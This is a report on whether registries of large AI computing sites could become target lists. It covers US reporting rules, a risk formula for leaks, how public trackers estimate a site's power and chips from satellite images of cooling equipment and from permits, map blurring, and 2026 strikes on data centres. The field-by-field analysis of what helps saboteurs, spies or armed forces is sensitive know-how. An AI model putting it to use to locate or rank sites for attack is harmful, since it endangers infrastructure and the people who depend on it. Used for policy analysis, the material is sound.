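# Security and confidentiality in registries of large AI computing sites

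## What a compute registry is and why it might become a target list

A compute registry is an official record of large AI computing sites ("compute" is short for computing power). A government or an international body keeps the registry, and the companies that run the sites declare what they have. Whoever holds the registry and decides who may see it is its custodian. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that chemical suppliers in the European Union and makers of products that contain nuclear material in the United States already have to register with a public authority.

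The sites of interest hold a frontier cluster, a group of networked AI chips large enough to train the most capable AI models of its time. A cluster that qualifies one year may be ordinary a few years later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even across several places. It adds that, in practice, the chips usually sit close together in large data centres because sending data over long distances wastes time. An entry in a compute registry therefore tends to correspond to a building with an address.

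Governments want a compute registry because frontier AI is otherwise hard to observe. Thousands of specialised chips that draw a great deal of electricity are harder to copy or hide than data and software. A regulator who knows where the large clusters are can work out which companies could build the most capable models and, if states ever agree on limits, check compliance. Sastry and colleagues think that public information gives only a rough picture of these clusters.

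A compute registry lists large AI computing sites, while a model registry lists AI systems and a chip registry tracks individual chips as they change owners. Proposals for all three raise the concern that someone who wants to harm what a registry lists could obtain it. This concern is greatest for compute registries because buildings cannot be moved.

### What operators would declare

Most proposals centre on each site's location, total computing power and operator. A separate field for the tenant also matters. Sastry and colleagues note that a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and that they rent most of that capacity to customers. Without a tenant field, a registry would show who owns the machines but not who trains models on them.

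A registry could also record a site's hardware (how many chips, of what type, in what network) and the electrical power it draws. McKernon and colleagues mention a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, for AI companies to disclose the number and types of their chips and the physical location of their compute. An operator might describe its physical and computer security measures as well.

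Some of these fields are more dangerous to leak than others. Permits, satellite images and company announcements often already reveal a site's address and much about its size and power supply, but companies do not normally publish their security measures. The harm from a leak also lasts longer for some fields, because an operator can change its guard routines but can hardly change a site's address.

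### The American reporting duty

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster" (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

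Biden left the exact definition to the Secretary and set an interim threshold. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and could together in theory perform 10^20 operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) per second for training AI. The networking condition excluded warehouses of machines that do not work together. Sastry and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, at 990 trillion operations per second, so the threshold equals roughly 101,000 H100s.

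The order also set a reporting threshold for models, at 10^26 total training operations. A cluster just at the cluster threshold would perform that many in 11.6 days at full capacity, or in about 39 days at the 30 per cent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could train a model of reportable size in weeks, which fits the idea of a frontier cluster well.

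Developers of the most capable models had a separate duty to tell the government about their training activities and about the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process and the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A developer that also owned a large cluster would fall under both duties, so the Commerce Department would hold the cluster's location and a description of its owner's defences. The description is far more useful to an attacker than the location.

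The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register 2024). Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a cluster spread over several buildings could in principle count as one. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

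The draft would require companies to declare clusters they planned to acquire or develop in the following six months as well as those they already had, so the file would include some clusters before they were built. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", promised to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act, and asked the public how to collect and store it. Yet the draft had companies send their quarterly notices by ordinary email. Their detailed answers would follow in a form that BIS would prescribe later.

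It is also unclear whether the rule would have produced a list of addresses. BIS repeated the duty to report each cluster's location in the preamble, but the draft's list of topics for follow-up questions did not mention location. It covered training activity, protective measures, ownership of weights, test results and other safety matters. BIS left the list open-ended, so it could still have asked for locations.

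The question became moot for the time being when President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, 2025). The revocation removed the instruction to collect information but did not affect the Defense Production Act, which BIS had relied on for its power to demand answers.

Commerce has since returned to the question of where AI chips are, through export controls. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued an interim final rule on foreign companies that use advanced American chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with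 American headquarters, subject to a reporting duty. Law firms differ on who has to report. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the American recipients must report monthly, while according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the duty falls on the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips.

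Congress has taken up the Chip Security Act, which would make BIS require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill contains a companion text. Both measures cover chips abroad, so neither would restore the 2023 duty to report clusters in the United States. But a government that tracks exported chips collects some of the same sensitive data and has the same problem of keeping it secure.

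### Sabotage, espionage and military strikes

Critics of registries have three different attackers in mind, and the arguments are easier to judge apart.

The clearest case is sabotage, where an individual or small group uses the registry to find a site they want to damage, out of opposition to AI, for money or on behalf of a foreign government. McKernon and colleagues, who favour a registry of models, warn that information on hardware locations "could render them targets for physical attacks, sabotage, or espionage". They also think hardware details could help someone attack a site's computer systems.

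A registry can be useful to spies in two ways. It can point them to the sites worth spying on, and it can itself be worth stealing, because its contents show how far each company and country has progressed. Sastry and colleagues describe the second risk when they call reported information "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". They are writing about reports of how much compute developers use for training, so the remark supports a worry about capacity and usage figures more directly than one about site addresses. They also argue that official demands for the location, capacity and operation of large data centres, which cloud companies often keep quiet, could open new ways for that information to leak.

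An enemy state would launch a military strike on frontier clusters only if it thought them worth destroying, either in a war or to prevent a rival from pulling ahead. The American government's reasoning lends some support to that view. BIS justified its proposed rule by arguing that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were coming to depend on AI models, and that the defence industry would need the most capable ones. An enemy planner could accept this argument and conclude that the clusters are worth targeting. A registry with both locations and capacities would let the planner rank them.

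Because of these risks, McKernon and colleagues advise against collecting detailed hardware information. They would instead ask developers for the total capacity of the clusters they use, and whether they run their models on their own machines or through a named cloud provider. That is sensible for a registry of models, where hardware is a side issue. It is less adequate for a compute registry, because the custodian cannot send an inspector to a site without knowing where it is.

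### How a list reaches an attacker

An attacker gains nothing from a registry that he never sees, so the route matters as much as the contents.

The custodian of a registry may publish it, as many registries of ordinary products do. If it does not, someone may request the records under a law such as the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. Hackers may also break into the custodian's systems. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which a group based in China accessed 22.1 million records. They also cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US programme for high-risk chemical plants as precedents for storing sensitive information securely.

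An insider may pass the list on, for money or out of conviction. Sastry and colleagues describe a less obvious leak, in which staff move between the regulator and competing firms, or from one country to another, and take what they know with them. This can do damage even if no one breaks a rule.

The remaining route is deliberate sharing with a foreign state. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to work together across borders, and imagine that countries may one day use a common one. Sharing among allies adds custodians and places where the file can leak. Under an arms-control agreement between rivals, the state whose missiles worry the critics may receive the declarations directly, without needing to hack anything.

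### A test for added risk

What counts against a registry is the harm that it adds, over and above what attackers could do anyway with public traces: satellite images, permits, utility filings, company statements and any other openly available sign of a site. A simple formula captures this for each attacker:

added risk = q × (s_list − s_open) × H

Here q is the chance that the attacker obtains the list, s_list is the chance that an attack succeeds with the list, s_open is the chance that it succeeds with public traces alone, and H is the harm from a successful attack. Without a registry, the expected harm is s_open × H. With one, the attacker has the list with probability q, so the expected harm is q × s_list × H + (1 − q) × s_open × H. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the formula.

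Both values of s should cover every step of a successful attack, including the decision to try. A list that draws someone to a site he would never have thought of raises s_list even if it contains nothing about how to get in. The difference between the two values can be zero, if the attacker already knows everything on the list, or negative, if openness makes an attack less likely.

Suppose a government is choosing between publishing the addresses of its large clusters and keeping the operators' full security plans in a protected file. Suppose also that an attacker using only public information has a 10 per cent chance of success at a given site, a figure invented for this example.

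| Register (all numbers invented) | q | s_open | s_list | q × (s_list − s_open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published addresses | 1 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Protected file of security plans | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

Anyone can read the addresses in the open register, but they help an attacker very little because most were already easy to find. The security plans in the guarded register would double an attacker's chance of success, but he has only a one-in-twenty chance of getting them. Each register adds half a percentage point to the chance of a successful attack, which is five million dollars of expected harm per site if an attack would cost a billion dollars. A guarded register that collects a lot can therefore be as risky as an open one that collects little.

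A custodian can also use these numbers to see which precautions would reduce risk most. Halving the chance of a leak from the protected file halves the added risk, to 0.0025. Removing the security plans and keeping only the addresses, still protected, cuts it to 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, a twentieth of the original figure. The gap would be narrower with some other numbers, but collecting less reduces the risk even if the protections fail.

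The value of q combines the risks from several routes by which a confidential file can leak. For example, the protected file might have a 2 per cent chance of being lost to hackers and a 1 per cent chance each of being lost through a records request, an insider and a foreign partner. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.049, close to the 0.05 in the table. Guarding against hackers alone would leave more than half of that risk.

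The formula uses the same harm, H, with and without the list, which is reasonable if the attacker has already picked a site. But a list that includes capacities may lead an attacker to choose the most important site in the country instead of a minor one. The added risk is then q × (s_list × H_list − s_open × H_open), where H_list is the harm at the site the attacker picks with the list and H_open is the harm at the site they would otherwise have picked. Capacity figures can therefore add risk even when they make no site easier to attack.

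A single breach exposes every site at once, which a site-by-site sum does not capture. Suppose there are 40 sites, again an invented number, and an attacker able to attack all of them. Both registers in the table add 0.2 successful attacks on average. With published addresses, that small increase is there from the start, and operators can plan for it. With the protected file, there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 5 per cent chance that all 40 sites become easier to attack together, which would add four successful attacks. Exposing all the sites at once hardly matters if the attacker is a lone saboteur who can reach only one, but it matters a great deal if an armed force could strike dozens in a single night. Operators might not learn of the theft in time to change their plans.

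## What public sources already reveal, and what a registry would add

The added risk of a compute registry depends on how much an attacker can learn without it. The best guide is the work of people who track AI data centres without help from the companies that run them. The most thorough of them work at Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a free online database of the largest sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, a visitor who clicks a circle on the database's map sees the site from above, along with its owner, estimates of its cost and power, and older images that show how construction progressed.

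### How outsiders find and measure a site

Epoch AI's researchers first have to learn that a site exists. According to their *Methodology*, leads come from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and their own older list of chip clusters. The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident, while looking at satellite images of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

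A lead often gives only a town or a county. The researchers then search satellite images of the area, many of them free, for recently cleared land and compare any large buildings with the same company's buildings elsewhere. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. If the images are inconclusive, the researchers can often find a permit with the exact address by searching written sources with AI tools.

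Permits also give a good idea of a site's size. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications often include the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Companies volunteer further details. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted several times about the data centres of his company xAI.

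The next stage turns these clues into numbers. Chips give off nearly all the electricity they use as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the computers draw. The researchers built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates the capacity of a unit from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. They then calculate:

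IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

IT power is the power the computers draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the maximum power of the whole site divided by that of its computers. The researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless they have better evidence. They seldom know the type of chip, so they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

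As an invented example, suppose a satellite image shows 24 cooling units of 5.5 megawatts each, or 132 megawatts in all. If the cooling capacity is 1.1 times the computers' power, the computers draw 120 megawatts. If the whole site uses 1.2 times as much power as the computers (a PUE of 1.2), it draws 144 megawatts. If each chip uses 1,000 watts and the equipment around it raises that by a factor of 1.74, the site holds about 69,000 chips. If each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.979 × 10^15 for Nvidia's H100, the site has the computing power of about 87,000 H100s. At the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power that the researchers assume, the site would cost about $4.6 billion.

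### Errors and coverage

The researchers expect an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. The invented site could therefore be equivalent to 62,000 to 122,000 H100s. The American reporting threshold of 2023 equalled about 101,000, so the public estimate could not settle whether the operator had to report the site. The threshold also depended on how fast the machines were networked, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. A regulator would need a registry to find out whether the site met the threshold, but an attacker looking only for a big site would not need one.

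The cooling model estimated that seven towers at a Google building in Omaha provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling, close to the roughly 212 implied by the water flow in a permit. Estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power for each building at Abilene, and the researchers settled on 147. Where another value was available for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. The researchers had tuned the model on those same values, however, so its errors at a new site may be larger. Product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be as little as half or as much as double the prediction.

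Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers first estimated the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model cannot be applied to them, although one building can house tens of thousands of chips.

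Forecasts are less reliable than measurements. When it launched the hub, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to pass one gigawatt of total power in May 2026. Its later ranking of the five largest sites by IT power does not include Prometheus, although the fifth site has only 473 megawatts. Construction may have fallen behind schedule, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimate or changed how it draws the site's boundary.

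The hub's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 it had 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide, which the researchers rounded to 15 per cent. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated the hub's coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The hub has since listed as many as 96 sites with 19.6 gigawatts of total power capacity, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

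Some of the other half of the world's AI compute is probably in well-known buildings that the researchers have not yet covered, rather than hidden. They mostly leave out data centres that opened before 2024, give priority to the largest, and add a planned site only after construction has begun. But the interval is so wide that they do not know how much they are missing, and neither does an attacker who relies on their work.

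### Other public lists

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, tested how much satellite images can show on their own. It followed a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. Images from May 2024 already showed two fenced construction yards, but nothing about them pointed to a data centre. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed the foundations were unfinished. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

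FAS concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding sites from scratch. Once a building is running, they show little, because only the vehicles outside change. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. FAS accepts that a satellite cannot see indoors but defends rough estimates of capacity. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, estimates based on cooling ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

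Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so even a lone saboteur could afford them. He would still need to know where to look, and he would usually learn that from a news story, a permit or a company's web page. Google publishes a directory of its data centres. Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, compile lists from permits and news. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a more detailed model to companies. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes another free tracker, which draws on air permits, planning registers, county land records and the American environmental regulator's register of facilities. FAS found no single public database that was complete, and the lists vary in accuracy.

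Less information is public about projects outside the United States. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024 for projects in 193 countries. They found 775 in 123 of them, worth $360 billion. They could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects (36 per cent by value), and the number of chips was not public for most. Some governments deliberately under-report, especially on supercomputers, and Richardson, Yi and colleagues think the gaps in their data are worst in China.

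Computer scientists have published the TOP500, the oldest public list of powerful computers, twice a year since 1993. Owners submit their machines' results on a standard test, which times the solution of a very large set of linear equations. An entry gives the machine's name, owner, country, number of processor cores and measured speed, and often its power consumption. Taking part is voluntary, and most of the largest AI clusters have never appeared. Chinese centres have largely stopped entering their newest machines. The TOP500 therefore shows that governments and universities can accept an open list of their fastest computers, but it provides little evidence of how a registry would affect owners with more to hide, because those owners do not take part.

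### Taking information back

Developers often try to keep projects out of public view by signing non-disclosure agreements with local officials. University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* gives the best count. The sociologist Eric Bonds and his student Viktor Newby sent freedom-of-information requests to all 31 Virginia localities with an existing or proposed data centre, and 25 had at least one such agreement. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that agreements around Fredericksburg often cover a project's size and its energy and water needs, and sometimes the company's name.

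Counts from other states are lower but less complete. Wisconsin Watch's *At least four Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026) reports agreements in four of seven major projects. Indiana Public Media's *How NDAs are hiding data center details from the public* (2026) reports them in seven of 46. The Indiana journalists then sent records requests to 26 communities. Two had signed agreements, 12 said they had no relevant records and 12 never answered, so seven is a minimum.

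These agreements work for a time. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the city's development body signed one in December 2023 with a shell company called Balloonist LLC. The document mentioned neither Meta nor a data centre, and the project stayed out of view for more than a year. In Morgan County, Indiana, officials rezoned a site of nearly 400 acres in February 2025 for an unnamed company. The public knew the site's location but did not learn whose it was until Google came forward in October. In Tucson, Arizona, the name of Amazon's cloud business came out when someone sent a journalist the wrong document, according to *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*, published by Boondoggle, a newsletter that campaigns against such deals.

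Developers use nondisclosure agreements mostly for commercial reasons. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, quotes a consultant to developers who says that her clients want to stop rival towns from learning which properties they are considering, and to protect their tenants' names, their financing and their designs. She also calls a data centre project the "worst kept secret ever", because the building workers tell the whole town. The practice is now declining. Microsoft gave up such agreements with local governments in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November, though their pledges do not always bind their partners and contractors. Pennsylvania's governor has banned the agreements at the agencies he oversees, according to WWNO's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026).

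Non-disclosure agreements hide a project mainly before construction starts. The draft US rule of 2024 would have covered this period, because it applied to planned clusters. At that stage, a registry would contain names and sizes that the public could not find elsewhere. Rival companies and foreign intelligence services would value this information, but a saboteur would have little to damage that early.

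Governments have also tried to remove sites from maps. FAS's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* reported in 2018 that Yandex, a Russian search company with a satellite map service, had blurred more than 300 sites in Israel and Turkey. The blurred patches revealed the location and exact outline of each site. The researcher, Matt Korda, could then look up the same places on Google Earth, where they were still visible at lower resolution. The blurring also confirmed the locations of four Israeli missile batteries that he had already identified by other means.

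At the time Yandex had not blurred anything in Russia, but that changed after Ukraine began to strike deep inside the country. ERR News' *Russia orders Yandex Maps to blur military and strategic sites* reports that in December 2024 a Moscow court ordered the company to mask an oil refinery at Ryazan that Ukraine had attacked several times. In June 2025 iDNES.cz, a Czech news site, reported that Yandex had blurred several defence plants in Moscow, reportedly on the defence ministry's orders. All of the plants remained visible on Google Maps.

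Nordic and Baltic journalists later searched all of western Russia and found about 120 blurred areas. Antena 3's *Rușii au dezvăluit din greșeală unde-și ascund siturile militare secrete* gives their breakdown of 119 of these, including 31 defence-industry sites, 29 air bases and 16 air-defence, radar and communications sites. Anyone could have compiled the same list, but it would have contained errors. Yandex had blurred some nuclear power plants and not others, and one blurred area contained a linen shop, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *Yandex почав приховувати військові об’єкти в Росії*.

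Johan Huovinen, who teaches strategy at the Swedish Defence University, told the journalists that blurring should make it harder for Ukraine to choose targets, because planners study the types of building and antenna on a site. Korda thinks blurring is not worth the trouble, since analysts can buy images from another company and hostile states have their own satellites. Riho Ühtegi, a retired Estonian general, compares it with the white patches on Soviet maps, which were meant to hide sites from the country's own citizens and so hinder spies and saboteurs. He says blurring never worked against an enemy state, though it may hinder someone with only a public map.

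In the latest case, RBC-Ukraine's *"Яндекс" скрыл на картах дата-центры в четырех областях РФ* reported on 8 October 2026, the day of a Ukrainian drone strike on a Yandex data centre, that Yandex had blurred four of its data centres on its map and that the map no longer named them when a user entered their addresses. The Russian outlet Verstka discovered the change. RBC-Ukraine says nobody knows when Yandex made it, while Fakty ICTV's *Скільки дата-центрів у Яндекса* dates it to 8 October, after the strike. If Fakty ICTV is right, Yandex hid the sites after Ukraine had already found one of them. The Fakty ICTV article also names the towns of all five Yandex data centres and cites Yandex's own website for the number of servers and supercomputers.

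Blurring draws attention to a site because it is selective and visible. A site hidden without a visible trace is harder to notice. Yandex has also drawn non-existent forests over military sites, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сервис "Яндекс-Карты" скрывает на картах военные объекты*, and FAS's *Israel’s Official Map Replaces Military Bases with Fake Farms and Deserts* describes a similar practice in Israel. FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) warns that image-generating AI could make such changes almost undetectable, which would mislead analysts who depend on public maps but not another country's military intelligence. A supplier can also withhold all its images of a large area, so that the gap does not point to any one site. In spring 2026, the satellite company Planet stopped releasing its images of the Middle East at the American government's request.

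A custodian should be wary of selective removal for the same reason. If a government kept its registry secret but redacted the permits of every site on it, anyone could reconstruct most of the registry by collecting the redacted permits. To restrict permits without revealing the sites, the government would have to restrict them for a much larger class of buildings, which would deprive the public of far more information.

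### A test from 2004

*America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) offers a way to decide which information is worth restricting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two federal mapping agencies asked Baker's team at RAND, an American research organisation, whether official maps, charts and aerial images could help attackers, and how officials should decide what to withhold.

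*Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 RAND study, used a range of imagined attacks on infrastructure, military and cultural sites to work out what information attackers would need. It then surveyed 465 federal sources, searching more than 5,000 websites, and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. Fewer than 6 per cent of these looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1 per cent, at most six datasets, were both useful and hard to find elsewhere. The study found none that were essential to an attacker. It also checked more than 300 sources outside the federal government and often found the same information there, or better.

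The researchers explain that choosing and locating a target is easy because so much information is available, but planning an attack takes detailed, recent knowledge of a site's interior, weak points and security, which its owners do not normally publish. Attackers are therefore more likely to learn this from direct observation, textbooks or people who know that kind of facility. They can also change the target or the method to suit the information they have.

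The study recommends asking whether a piece of information would help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack, whether the attacker could easily get it elsewhere, and whether the security benefit of restricting it would outweigh the harm to the public.

The address of a well-known data centre would help an attacker choose a target, but attackers can easily find it elsewhere. Addresses and power figures are also useful to the public. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra ones, and an image from October showed 12. Hiding the site would have protected it very little and would have made it much harder for residents to bring that complaint. A security plan would also help an attacker, but attackers could not easily get it elsewhere, and the public has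 little use for it.

The study is an imperfect guide to registries. It is more than twenty years old, and researchers can now order satellite photographs of a site and use software to search thousands of permits. It also makes an exception for places whose importance is not widely known, such as a choke point in a power grid or telecommunications network. A registry that recorded which clusters share a power or data connection would contain that kind of information, so its custodian has good reason not to ask for it.

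The study's most serious weakness is that the researchers left out new sensitive information that someone might create by combining datasets, as a registry does. It therefore supports the claim that an individual address is seldom sensitive, but it cannot show that a full list of addresses and capacities is harmless.

Epoch's hub has already combined the public traces of the largest sites and published them with a ranking. A government registry could add completeness and certainty, which attackers would value differently. A saboteur needs only one site, and the hub already lists dozens. An armed force that wanted to cripple a country's AI industry would need to find nearly all of the country's sites, and would want to know which ones it could ignore.

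### Field by field

The table applies the first two of the study's tests to the fields that a registry might contain.

| Field | What is public | What a registry would add | Who would gain most from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Public for most of the largest American sites, patchy elsewhere | Sites that trackers have missed, and planned sites | An armed force that wants the full list |
| Operator | Mostly public in the United States once construction is under way; unknown for 53 per cent of the projects that Richardson and colleagues found abroad | Names for the rest, and earlier | A saboteur with a grudge against one company |
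| Power | Partly public, through permits and estimates | Exact and current figures | An armed force that wants to rank sites |
| Chip count | Partly public, through company statements and estimates from power | Exact numbers and types, and how the chips are networked | Spies, and an armed force that wants to rank sites |
| Tenant | Partly public: some large deals are known, most shares are not | Who uses each site, and how much of it | Spies, and a saboteur hostile to one AI developer |
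| Timing of training runs | Almost entirely hidden | Dates, possibly in advance | Spies, and anyone who wants to interrupt a particular run |
| Security measures | Hidden, apart from what is visible from outside | Descriptions of the defences | A saboteur |

For the best-known sites, a registry's address field would add almost nothing to what is already public, although addresses are what people usually have in mind when they call a registry a target list. Other fields, such as the tenant, are more of a concern. For many sites, Epoch AI does not know who uses the machines or in what proportion, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their rental arrangements secret. A saboteur who wanted to harm one AI developer would find the tenant field more useful than the site's location.

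Power and chip count fall in between. A military planner could already rank the largest known sites using estimates that are off by a factor of about 1.4, and exact figures would only change the order of sites that were close together. Exact figures would help spies more, because a rival that knew how many chips of each type a company had, and how they were networked, could judge how large a model the company could train.

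Satellite images show construction, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders usually learn of a training run when the company releases the model or chooses to talk about it. The quarterly notices under the American draft rule would have revealed the timing of training runs, which no public trace supplies, though each notice would have lost much of its value once the run had finished.

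### Sites that leave few traces

The objection to registries is strongest for the varied group of sites that public sources miss, because the registry itself would reveal them.

Many of the sites that public sources miss are small. Epoch AI says that many data centres are below 100 megawatts and that together they could hold a significant amount of AI compute. FAS restricted its work to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack the usual outward signs. Most small sites would fall below any sensible threshold for a frontier cluster. But the American draft rule could have required a company to declare a large cluster made by linking several ordinary buildings. If the entry gave their addresses, it would identify buildings that nobody outside the company had connected with AI.

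When an AI developer rents half of a data centre, only the landlord and the tenant may know. Neighbours and permit offices already know that the building is a data centre, and trackers may have estimated its power, so a registry would add nothing by recording its address and power. Recording the tenant's name could make an ordinary commercial building a target, but a custodian could lower that risk by storing tenants' names separately from addresses.

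Public sources also reveal little about sites in countries that publish few records. Epoch AI relies on permits to see what a company plans to build, but local governments vary widely in what they put online, especially outside the United States. Satellite images are not much help without permits or press reports, because it is hard to find unknown sites from images alone. An attacker who depended on public sources would miss many of these sites, though a foreign intelligence service would miss fewer because it has its own satellites and other sources.

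A government has little reason to list its own secret military clusters in a civilian registry, and it could exempt them by law. Such an exemption would not work in an international registry. If rival states agreed to limit AI training and declare their clusters to each other, a declaration that left out secret sites would be nearly worthless, but one that included them could give a rival the location of a site its satellites had missed. Inspectors would find that entry the most useful, as would military officers choosing missile targets.

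## Attacks on data centres and what the attackers needed to know

According to Georgia Tech, an American university, no country had deliberately struck commercial data centres in wartime before March 2026. By December, armed forces had struck them in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia. These strikes, and a few plots by individuals and small groups, allow a first check on the fear that a compute registry would guide attackers. The check depends on what the attackers had to know in each case and whether they could have learned it from public traces.

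### The Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

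In September Amazon announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" stored only at two of the sites. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the statement and adds that most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or surviving copies.

*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports a claim by Iran's Fars News Agency that Iran deliberately hit the Bahrain site to find out what part it played in enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon, however, described only a drone strike close to its building, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. If Amazon is right, the damage in Bahrain is not evidence of how Iran chose its targets.

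Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia, who wrote the RUSI analysis, think it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two buildings in the Emirates. Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a data centre is a large target. To aim at them, Iran needed to know where the buildings were, and it has not explained how it found out. A state can find a large commercial building in several ways, including trade directories, construction news, satellite images and people on the ground.

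Jarnecki and Sylvia consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces ran anything at these sites, because cloud companies publish neither their client lists nor where they keep each client's data. The American armed forces use AWS, but perhaps not in the Gulf. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) cites legal researchers who point out that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special authorisation. The researchers knew of no such authorisation.

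Most of the motives Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest would not require that knowledge. By hitting any well-known American data centre, Iran could frighten investors away from the Gulf states, disrupt daily life and warn companies that support the American armed forces. NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier* offers a simpler explanation, that the sites may have been easy targets because they were large and had no air defences of their own.

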